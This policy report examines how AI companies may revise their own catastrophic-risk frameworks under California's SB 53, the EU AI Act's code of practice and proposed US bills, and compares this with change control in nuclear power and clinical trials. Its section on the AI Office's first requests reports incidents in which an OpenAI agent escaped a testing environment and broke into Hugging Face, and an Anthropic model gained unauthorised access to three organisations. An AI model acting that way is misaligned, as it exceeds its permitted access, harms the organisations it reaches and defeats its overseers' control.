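The company must publish a transparency report for the release on day 1. The report has to summarise the company's assessment of the model, but its required contents do not include recent changes to the framework. If the report describes the model as below the threshold while the company's website still shows the old threshold of 50%, the attorney general could argue that the statement is misleading. The company can largely avoid that problem by posting the new threshold before the release and withholding only its reason for the change.

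If the company does not post the new threshold, it is also unclear which version it had to comply with on day 1. The legal definition of a framework refers to documented protocols and does not mention publication, so a document that management adopted on day 0 might qualify. The 30-day period also implies that a modified framework can exist before the public sees it.

The attorney general could reasonably reply that SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework and to comply with it, which suggests that both duties concern the same text. If an unpublished amendment could take effect, a company accused of a breach could claim to have changed the rule the day before. The legislature also instructed courts to interpret the act liberally to further its purposes, and secret amendments would defeat the purpose of publication. A company that keeps its amendment private for 30 days is therefore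 taking a legal risk.

With the new text posted on day 0, the sequence appears lawful. By the time the company publishes its reason, customers have been using the model for 29 days. If critics find the reason unconvincing, SB 53 does not require the company to answer them, restore the threshold or withdraw the model.

The company could still be in breach if its own revision clause required more, such as a board vote or publishing the reason before the change took effect. It could also be liable for the period before day 0. If the model had scored 55% a week earlier and the old framework required protection as soon as a model crossed the threshold, the company would have failed to comply for that week, and raising the threshold afterwards would not undo the failure.

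The public would learn even less about a model that the company used only internally. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, but these assessments are exempt from the state's public records law. An unreleased model would have no transparency report, so the modified framework published on day 30 might be the first public sign of the change.

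### Anthropic's two documents

On 19 December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said this document would meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary, even where it "goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026.

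A company can reasonably keep the documents apart, because if every ambitious promise exposed it to a fine, its lawyers would advise it to promise less. A separate voluntary policy lets it describe what it thinks good practice requires. But the company may then be able to weaken its more ambitious promises without being legally required to justify the change.

The compliance framework goes further than the voluntary one in some areas. According to Anthropic's July 2026 summary, it covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harmful manipulation, none of which has a threshold in the current Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the voluntary policy in February 2026, it still had a legal commitment to assess them.

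Zhu reports that section 7.1 of the compliance framework commits Anthropic to a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. The wording is close to that of SB 53 but adds the changelog. The 30-day deadline gives Anthropic more time than the voluntary policy does.

The legal duty may also cover changes to Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The policy fits that definition even though it is called voluntary. On this reading, Anthropic had to justify version 3.0 of the policy and could be fined for breaking any promise in the current version.

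California's duties to publish, comply and justify seem more likely to cover only the compliance framework Anthropic has designated than to cover its voluntary policy as well. The duties apply to a framework that describes the company's approach to all ten subjects listed in the statute, and a voluntary policy doesn't have to address them all. The statute also refers to a developer's framework in the singular. However, its wording allows the broader reading too.

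The ban on misleading statements applies on either reading because it covers what a company says in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk. Under this ban, Anthropic could openly abandon a safeguard in its voluntary policy, but it could not knowingly claim to still be applying it.

### How the two documents have changed

Anthropic revised its compliance framework three times between March and July 2026. These revisions are the clearest examples of changes published under a clause modelled on SB 53. Zhu reprints the changelog, so readers can compare its dates with those of the voluntary policy.

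| Change to the voluntary policy | Related change to the compliance framework | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3.0, 24 February: general rewrite | Version 1.1, 2 March: risk tiers revised in all four categories | 6 days |
| Version 3.1, 2 April: AI research threshold redefined | Version 1.2, 8 June: AI research threshold revised | 67 days |
| Version 3.3, 26 May: threshold for new weapons redefined | Version 1.2, 8 June: threshold for new weapons revised | 13 days |
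| Version 3.4, 8 July: AI research threshold redefined again | Version 2, 24 July: AI research threshold aligned with version 3.4 | 16 days |

Only the last entry explicitly links a threshold change to a version of the voluntary policy. Still, the pattern suggests that when Anthropic changes a threshold shared by both documents, it usually makes the same change in the compliance framework, where the legal duty applies. If Anthropic had kept the two documents strictly separate, the law would not have required it to justify these changes.

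This also matters for Anthropic's determination in November that it had met the AI research threshold. If the July alignment was complete, the company had probably also crossed the corresponding tier in its compliance framework. It would then have a legal duty to do whatever the framework requires at that tier, even though Amodei described the company's later slowdown as voluntary.

The justifications are brief. The changelog entry for version 1.1 is 30 words long, and the only reason it gives for revising the tiers in all four categories is to align them better with Anthropic's "evolving threat models and capability assessments". It does not indicate which tiers became stricter. By comparison, Zhu counts more than 14,000 words in Anthropic's account of the February rewrite of its voluntary policy, a change that SB 53 may not have covered.

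Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions of its compliance framework from the portal that hosts it, so readers cannot compare them with later versions to learn what the short entries leave out. SB 53 requires a company to publish a modified framework but does not expressly require it to keep earlier versions online. When Anthropic welcomed the law in December, it wrote that companies could no longer abandon such commitments "quietly". Outsiders cannot easily verify this for Anthropic's own framework, because they can see that the tiers changed but not what they were before.

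Some commitments have moved between the voluntary policy and the compliance framework. Version 2.2 of the voluntary policy called for plans to audit the security programme. Anthropic expected the plans to include independent validation of its risk assessments, sample checks of its controls and tests by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 omitted this passage. Zhu found the nearest surviving commitment in the compliance framework, which states that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. The state can enforce that commitment, but it is much less specific than the omitted passage. Anthropic did not mention the move in its account of version 3.0.

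The penalties may encourage this kind of vagueness, because a law that enforces promises without setting a minimum gives every company a reason to make them less exact. A company that promises an annual test by three outside firms can be fined if it hires two, while a promise of "regular" testing is much harder to enforce. This doesn't establish why Anthropic chose the shorter wording.

### xAI's unexplained revision

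xAI's revision of June 2026 is a more direct test of the justification duty. Zhu compared it with the December 2025 version, in which xAI had declared its compliance with SB 53, and counted 44 material changes. Of the 34 that affected existing commitments, 24 weakened or removed them.

If these changes amounted to a material modification, xAI had to publish a justification by about 30 July. Zhu, whose study appeared in September, found no changelog, announcement or other account of the revision. He does not accuse xAI of breaking the law, and his search may have missed a statement. xAI could also argue that the framework as a whole had not changed materially, but that would be difficult after it removed every numerical threshold.

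Zhu also looked for a wider effect of SB 53. In their accounts of three revisions completed before 2026, companies did not clearly identify 60% of the material changes. For five later revisions, the figure was 67%. The sample is too small to show that the law had no effect. It is also a poor test of the law because one of the five later revisions was to Anthropic's voluntary policy and another was by Naver, a South Korean company that SB 53 may not cover.

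### The Midas Project's allegation

The best-known dispute under SB 53 is about compliance with a framework whose text had not changed. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI violated its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the model did not need the protection against misalignment because it lacked long-range autonomy.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and its experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that a less advanced OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous.

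Nolan confirms that the allegation was made publicly but does not mention a formal complaint to the state. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It is unclear whether an investigation followed.

OpenAI's duty to publish and justify a revision depends on whether it changed its framework or only clarified it. If the framework always had the narrower meaning, there was no modification to justify. If the broader reading was correct, OpenAI either broke the rule or changed it through a model's safety report. A change would have required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. A company that can describe a change as a clarification avoids both duties unless the attorney general is willing to challenge that description in court.

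According to Nolan, OpenAI disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant but did not argue that SB 53 did not cover it. Since May 2026, OpenAI has had a separate framework for legal compliance, so it could now try that argument too.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company basically has to choose its own safety plan, describe it honestly and follow it, and may change the plan as needed.

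### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, requires frontier developers to create and publish a framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic addresses the requirements of New York, California and the European Union through public documents that include the compliance framework. The separation between legal and voluntary promises therefore matters in New York too, because a company could satisfy several governments with one document and keep its more demanding thresholds in a separate, voluntary one.

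Members of Congress have proposed stronger controls, but none of the three main bills had become law by 4 December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others | Effect on a company that raises its own threshold |
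|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | The government could still block the model if it was dangerous |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | A licence for advanced models | The company would still need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Officials could see the model's test results for themselves, and a government limit could apply whatever the company's threshold |

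As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills focus on models and do not require a regulator to approve amendments to a company's framework. Requiring approval for a model's release could still matter more than requiring it for an amendment. In the earlier example, the company could raise its threshold from 50% to 60% on day 0, but under the MONITOR Act it could not release the model on day 1 without the government's approval. Approval before release would have less effect on a model the company kept for its own research, where a looser threshold might still determine which safeguards it used.

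Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach to new models. The SAFE AI Act would come closest to setting a threshold that companies could not change, because it would let the government limit the growth of capabilities. Most of its measures, however, would not start for 18 months.

A federal law could also have displaced California's duty to justify changes, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. The original FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current federal proposals would override stronger state laws.

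## The European Union's code of practice: changes reported to a regulator

A company that signs the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must send every revision of its safety framework to the AI Office within five business days. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission with sole authority to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The company does not need the office's consent, and a revision can take effect before the office has read it.

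### How the code relates to the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 55, reproduced by activeMind.legal, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. Providers of these models must assess and mitigate risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Until a European standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply.

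Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which appeared on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter contains the rules on frameworks. The Commission has confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but under the chapter's terms, following the code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

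The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list. It had announced before the first signatures that it would not sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

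Signing the code changes how a company proves that it complies with the Act, but not its duties under the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for signatories focuses on whether they follow the code. Other companies have to report their own measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, and they may face more requests for information and access to their models. A signatory can withdraw at any time. The AI Office reviews the code at least every two years, and signatories can decide whether to sign an updated version.

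### The revision rules, measure by measure

Measure 1.1 of the code requires every framework to describe how the company will update it. Google DeepMind's and xAI's published policies don't state who approves a change, but both companies have signed the code, so they must describe their update process to the AI Office.

Under Measure 1.3, a company updates its framework "as appropriate" to keep the information in it current and the framework "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted practice.

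The same measure requires the company to assess its framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market. The assessment is due sooner if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, "has been or will be materially undermined". A serious incident can provide such grounds, even if it involved another developer's similar model.

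The assessment has to cover whether the framework suits the company's models now and over the next 12 months. It also has to list and explain any failures to follow the framework since the last assessment. If a model crossed a threshold on Monday without the required safeguards and the company raised the threshold on Friday, the assessment should record the days in between as a breach of the old rule.

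For "any update", Measure 1.3 requires the company to include a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and a date. This requirement is broader than California's, which makes companies justify only material changes. But the measure doesn't specify how detailed the changelog must be, so an entry as short as the 30 words Anthropic wrote about its revised risk tiers in March 2026 might be enough.

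An update is "confirmed" once it "has received required approvals under the applicable governance procedures", which the company writes itself. Measure 8.1 requires the company to assign oversight of systemic risk, and suggests a board committee or another independent body. OpenAI has assigned it to its Irish subsidiary's board. But the measure does not require that body to approve updates, so a company could let its chief executive confirm one alone.

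Measure 1.4 requires the company to give the AI Office "(unredacted) access" to the updated framework "within five business days" of its confirmation. If a company's approval process is vague, it will be unclear when the five days begin.

The public is entitled to much less than the regulator. Under Measure 10.2, a company publishes a summary of its framework and updates only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove sensitive commercial information.

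| | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| Updated framework | Full text within five business days of confirmation | A summary where necessary, with no deadline |
| Changelog | Part of every update | No express duty to publish it |
| Test results for a new model | Detailed results in a Model Report, normally due by release | A high-level description where necessary |
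| Records of key decisions on risk | On request | Nothing |

OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of the framework it maintains under the code, so the AI Office should have a fuller text than outsiders do. If xAI's unexplained revision of June 2026 also changed its framework under the code, xAI owed the AI Office a changelog with reasons, but outsiders cannot tell whether it sent one.

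### Notification without approval

Suppose again that a company raises its threshold from 50% to 60% on a Monday and on Tuesday releases a model that scores 55%. The company has until the following Monday to give the AI Office the new framework, and by then customers will have had the model for six days.

The office should learn of the problem sooner from the Model Report, which must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.7 requires the company to submit this report by the time it releases the model. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may take up to 15 more business days, but it must send an interim report with the justification straight away. An official who has the old framework on file could see on Tuesday that the company was relying on a different threshold.

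The code does not require the company to wait for a reply. The office does not have to reply, and its silence does not count as approval.

Measure 1.1 might impose a waiting period on threshold changes, because it requires a company to have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. If this applied to updates, the company could not rely on a threshold it had raised the day before. The text better supports the narrower reading, that the requirement excludes updates, because the sentence is in the measure on creating a framework and the code usually mentions updates separately where they are included. But by its own terms the code should be interpreted to serve its purpose of reducing systemic risk, and the two-week rule would serve that purpose poorly if a company could avoid it with a last-minute amendment.

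The Model Report also makes it harder for a company to loosen an obligation without amending its framework. The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the model's risks and explain how the company ran and scored the tests. If a company replaced ten laboratory tasks with harder ones but had also run the old tasks on the new model, it would have to report the old score too. A company that cited a test's imprecision as its reason for finding a model below a threshold would have to comply with Measure 4.1, which requires a safety margin for uncertainty. In the earlier example, a ten-point margin of error would count against a model that scored 55%.

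### How far a company may relax its own tiers

The code calls thresholds "systemic risk tiers". Measure 4.1 requires a company to define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company must explain how it uses them and why this keeps the risk acceptable. Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

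The company itself decides what risk is acceptable. Measure 1.3 allows it to update its framework at any time, and no measure prohibits a looser tier or requires a company to keep the old tier for a model that has already crossed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that companies set their own criteria, but it overstates the protection when it argues that defining those criteria in advance prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

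Under the code, signatories must always have tiers for four risks: weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't drop nuclear weapons or manipulation from its framework, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with parts of their voluntary policies. It also can't replace a measurable tier with an untestable phrase, and it must be able to defend the result as state of the art. These rules give the AI Office grounds to object, although a company could answer that better science had shown the old threshold to be too cautious.

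It is uncertain how strictly the office applies them. OpenAI's public summary has three tiers for each of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. Either the unpublished framework has a tier for it, or OpenAI does not yet meet Measure 4.1 for that risk.

### Pointing to competitors' models

The code has no general clause that lets a company lower its safeguards because a rival has done so. The company has to judge the risks "stemming from the model", meaning its own model.

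A company could still take competitors' models into account when estimating that risk. Measure 3.1 suggests studying the capabilities of other models on the market, and the code describes weapons risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" without specifying the baseline. A company could therefore argue, as under Microsoft's framework, that its own model adds little to what is already available. OpenAI has ruled out this argument for one tier by measuring help to novices against the tools available in 2021, but the code did not require that baseline.

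The code expressly exempts a model from Commitment 6, on protection against theft and unauthorised access, if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download. This exception is narrower than Google DeepMind's clause, because a rival's poorly guarded but unpublished model does not count. But the code doesn't specify how to compare capabilities, so a company might call a model inferior based on general benchmarks even if it was better at virology. The company must still maintain filters and other safety measures for an exempt model.

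### The "similarly safe or safer" provision

Appendix 2 reduces a company's duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks apart from negligible or minor differences, and have no other known feature that would materially increase the risk.

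The reference model must count as safe. It must either have gone through the code's full risk assessment, with a Model Report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A reckless competitor's model, the usual trigger for an escape clause, therefore could not serve as the reference.

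A competitor's model would rarely qualify as a reference model, because the company needs enough insight into the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The code presumes that a company has this insight into its own models and into models for which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights.

For a model that qualifies, a company can skip several checks:

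- independent external evaluation before release;
- free access for outside evaluators after release;
- the six-monthly update of the Model Report;
- publication of a summary of the Model Report.

If all of a company's models qualify, it also doesn't have to publish a summary of its framework, so the public might not hear of a revision.

The provision does not authorise a company to raise a tier, waive a safeguard or skip the notice to the AI Office. But it could extend the effects of a tier that the company had already loosened. A model that the company assessed and found acceptable under the looser tier could become the reference for the next model, which would then avoid external evaluation. The AI Office could object that there were reasonable grounds to doubt the reference model's safety.

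### What the AI Office can do about a weaker framework

The European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act allows the Commission and its AI Office to request information (Article 91), conduct evaluations (Article 92), request corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101).

If a revision appeared to weaken a company's policy, the office could start by asking for the analysis behind it. A company that supplied misleading information could be fined. If the answers were insufficient to assess compliance, the office could evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model and its source code. It could also evaluate the model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

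The Commission's power to order changes is less direct. Article 93 lets it request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but omits Article 55, on systemic risk. To require better safeguards, the Commission needs an evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. The article does not mention restoring an old threshold, though the Commission could make the company protect the model as if that threshold still applied, while the looser text remained in the framework.

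The Commission can also make a company's commitments binding, but only if the company first offers them during talks with the office. Such commitments come closest to a promise that management cannot revise, since amending the framework would not release the company from the Commission's decision.

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far above California's $1 million per violation. The Commission must show that the company intentionally or negligently broke the Act or failed to comply with a request under it. Breaking the code is not a separate ground for a fine, so a missed five-day deadline would matter mainly as evidence that the company was neglecting its duties under Article 55.

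These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force six days earlier, delayed other parts of the Act but did not affect these powers, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the new dates for high-risk AI systems as December 2027 and August 2028. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The detailed procedure for evaluations and fines followed on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

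The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with companies its first tool of choice, and reserves its formal powers for when these are not sufficient. An official may therefore persuade a company to withdraw a bad amendment without anyone outside hearing of it. Officials may not have time to examine every amendment. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

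### The first requests

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that these requests concerned the summer's incidents, in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Its questions covered security, external evaluation and monitoring.

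Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The OpenAI agent was in a testing environment when it escaped. If the Act does not cover a company's own tests, the office would also have a weaker basis for challenging a threshold that the company loosened for internal use.

On 5 December, *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a summary of American reports by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, said that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month, again over the incidents. No public report describes the AI Office using its powers against a change to a safety framework.

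## Change control in nuclear power and clinical trials, and proposals for AI

In California and the European Union, an AI company can raise its own threshold first and explain the change afterwards. A US nuclear operator needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before relaxing an operating limit in its licence, and a doctor needs approval from an ethics board before raising the dose in a drug trial. Both fields let some changes go ahead without prior approval, and AI companies could copy how they decide which changes need it.

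### What a nuclear operator may change alone

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, its procedures and the calculations that show it is safe. Section 50.59 of the federal energy regulations (eCFR, *Changes, tests, and experiments*) lets the operator depart from that description without the NRC's approval on two conditions. The first is that the change does not require an amendment to the technical specifications, which are the operating limits written into the licence. The operator therefore cannot relax any of those limits without the NRC's approval.

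The second condition is that the change meets none of eight criteria. The operator needs a licence amendment before it goes ahead if the change would:

- more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident that the report has evaluated;
- more than minimally increase the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
- more than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident;
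- more than minimally increase the consequences of such a malfunction;
- make a new type of accident possible;
- make possible a malfunction with a new kind of result;
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- depart from the method of evaluation behind the plant's safety analyses.

An operator could replace a cooling pump with an equally reliable one on its own authority. If the new pump was cheaper but failed noticeably more often, the operator would have to apply for approval first. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* attributes the current rule to operators' inconsistent application of the earlier criteria. California's law on AI frameworks leaves "material modification" undefined, so developers could apply it inconsistently too.

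The last criterion restricts changes of method, which most AI frameworks do not. An operator may adjust part of a method if the results stay essentially the same or err on the side of safety. It may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved that method for the purpose. NRC staff concluded in 1997 that, to justify a change to the plant, an operator had to analyse the plant before and after the change with the same valid method, and could not compare results from two different methods. By this standard, an AI company would need approval for a new test if it replaced ten tasks its model had solved with ten harder ones, and so lowered the score from 55 to 45.

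For every change it makes without NRC approval, the operator must record why the change did not need a licence amendment. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of each change and a summary of the evaluation. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures and of tests for five years. Inspectors can therefore check the operator's reasoning later. One weakness is that the operator compares each new change with a report that already includes its earlier changes, so several minimal increases in risk could add up.

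### How an amendment reaches the public

An operator that applies for an amendment must analyse whether it involves a "significant hazards consideration". Under eCFR's *Issuance of amendment*, an amendment involves none if it would not significantly increase the probability or consequences of a known accident, create the possibility of a new kind of accident, or significantly reduce a safety margin. The NRC must be particularly sensitive to requests with irreversible consequences.

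The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has explained that, whatever procedure it follows, it cannot issue a license amendment without reasonable assurance that the amendment will not endanger public health and safety.

FindLaw reproduces the steps for an amendment that the NRC's staff provisionally consider free of significant hazards. The agency publishes a notice that describes the amendment and gives the staff's view, then allows 30 days for comments. It normally waits until the 30 days are over before granting the amendment. If it still finds no significant hazard, the amendment takes effect when the NRC issues it, even if critics have asked for a hearing, which takes place afterwards. If the NRC finds a significant hazard, it offers a hearing before it decides.

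The operator must also send its application to the state where the plant is located. The NRC considers the state's comments, but the state cannot veto the amendment or force a delay. The state's position resembles that of Anthropic's Trust, except that a regulator makes the final decision instead of the company's own board.

The NRC can skip the advance notice if a delay would force a plant to shut down or reduce its output, provided the amendment involves no significant hazard. The operator has to explain why it could not avoid the emergency. If it created the emergency by applying too late, the NRC refuses to skip the notice. AI companies have often revised their frameworks shortly before a release, and a similar rule would give them a reason to start the revisions earlier.

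Section 50.59 may become looser. Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the NRC proposed a 553-page package of changes in July 2026, following an executive order by President Trump. One change would let operators use calculated probabilities of core damage and of a large early release of radiation to show that an increase in risk is minimal. Another would let them adopt new methods of analysis without separate approval if the NRC had approved their process for checking such methods. The NRC expects the whole package to save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion. gHale (2026) reports in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that in late October the NRC completed its first major change to reactor rules under the order, on a different subject. The proposal on section 50.59 was not yet final at that point.

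The second change could help with Anthropic's objection that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one. The board could instead approve the process for replacing tests, including a rule that every new test must run alongside the old one.

### Why a trial waits for its ethics board

In the United States, an ethics board for medical research is called an institutional review board, or IRB. It often belongs to the hospital or university that runs the trial, but under the rules in eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations*, the managers there may not approve a study that the board has not approved. They may still reject one that it has.

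Once a trial is under way, researchers may not change it until the board has approved the change, "except where necessary to eliminate apparent immediate hazards" to participants. For a trial of a new drug, the company or institution behind it must also submit the change to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The regulation, as reproduced by LegalFix, allows these two steps in either order. *Protocol Amendments*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), gives examples of changes that need an amendment, such as raising the dose, removing a control group and eliminating a safety test. Adding a safety test also requires an amendment, so researchers cannot skip the procedure merely because they think a change makes the trial safer.

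A board normally votes at a meeting with a majority of its members present, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. The chair or an experienced member can approve a minor change alone, but only the full board can reject one. The board also decides which projects need someone other than the researcher to confirm that no material change has taken place since its last review. AI companies have no equivalent check for unreported changes to a test.

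*IRB Review of Protocol and Informed Consent Changes in Cooperative Group Protocols* (2008), a memo from the US Office for Human Research Protections, sets out the procedure when a cancer trial reveals a new risk. Researchers must stop enrolling patients until the institutional review board (IRB) has approved a consent form that describes the risk. The board must reconsider whether the benefits still justify the trial and whether patients will understand the new description. Researchers can tell patients already in the trial about the risk at once. They can also start extra safety checks right away if these are necessary to protect patients from an immediate hazard.

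Small corrections do not stop enrolment. If the approved form lists the chance of dizziness as 10% and new data suggest 12%, researchers can keep using the old form until the board approves the new one. The regulations do not define "minor", so boards have considerable discretion over which changes qualify. If the trial's sponsor calls a change minor and the chair disagrees, the change goes to a full meeting.

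The University of Wisconsin–Madison IRB's *changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* describes changes made under the emergency exception as rare. It requires researchers to report each change within 14 business days, or five for trials of medical devices, and to explain why it could not wait.

### What carries over to AI

Change control in nuclear power and clinical trials sorts changes by their possible consequences, regardless of the length of the edit. In May 2025, Anthropic changed only one footnote, but the change excluded a group of insiders from the potential thieves its security standard covered. A nuclear operator that similarly narrowed the threats covered by its safety analysis could hardly treat the change as editorial.

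Changes that reduce risk can also take effect sooner than changes that increase it. A nuclear operator can adopt more cautious assumptions in an existing calculation without approval, and a researcher can lower a dangerous dose the same day. One exception is the NRC's emergency procedure, which can speed up an amendment that keeps a plant running, though the NRC must first find that the amendment involves no significant hazard.

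The comparison with AI has limits. The NRC can refuse an amendment and an ethics board can suspend a trial, whereas no US federal law requires a licence for an AI model. Nuclear engineers also have established measures of risk, such as the yearly probability of core damage. METR's estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic, by contrast, ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Given a range that wide, a company and its reviewer could disagree indefinitely about whether an increase in risk was "more than minimal".

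Nuclear power also has a longer operating record than AI. The NRC writes that existing plants have decades of operating data, while new reactor designs often lack extensive experimental data when their developers first apply for a licence. AI developers are closer to the position of new reactor developers, and their technology changes much faster. This supports their case for frequent revision, but it also means that nobody has a long safety record to justify a looser threshold.

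Ethics boards also consider a narrower range of risks. They weigh the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the value of the knowledge. Under the regulations, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge. Those effects are the main concern for an AI threshold, because a model that helps someone build a biological weapon endangers people who never used the model or agreed to any risk.

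### What reviewers have asked of AI frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats revision mostly as desirable. It proposed seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F, when only four companies had published a framework. One indicator, "Revisions", is whether the company continually reviews its framework and updates it where appropriate. Ideally, the framework would also state the conditions under which it is valid and when the company must update it before continuing development or deployment.

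The "Revisions" indicator does not cover who approves an update or whether it loosens a commitment. A company that weakened its framework every six months could score well on it, although it should lose marks for credibility, the criterion on whether the framework would keep risks acceptable. Under a separate indicator that comes closer to independent control, Alaga and colleagues wanted independent experts to review the framework's effectiveness when the company first drafts it and at every update. They also wanted the people who oversee a framework to be separate from those who carry it out.

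METR's latest survey of common elements, from December 2025, describes companies' practices and makes no recommendations, but the clauses it quotes show how far companies are from the practice in nuclear power or clinical trials. Of the twelve clauses, only those of Anthropic, Magic and G42 identify who approves a change, and only Anthropic and Magic give the decision to the board. OpenAI's clause refers to its standard decision-making process without naming an approver. G42 promises a yearly external review of its framework. None of the clauses sets a waiting period between proposing a change and adopting it.

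Stelling and colleagues produced their ratings for the nonprofit SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. Risk governance is one of their four main dimensions. Their request for a log of changes and the reasons for them is modest by the standards of those industries.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies separately on safety frameworks and on governance and accountability. Neither grade is for revision alone. The table gives the results for the companies whose clauses appear in earlier sections, except Microsoft, which is not in the index.

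| | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |

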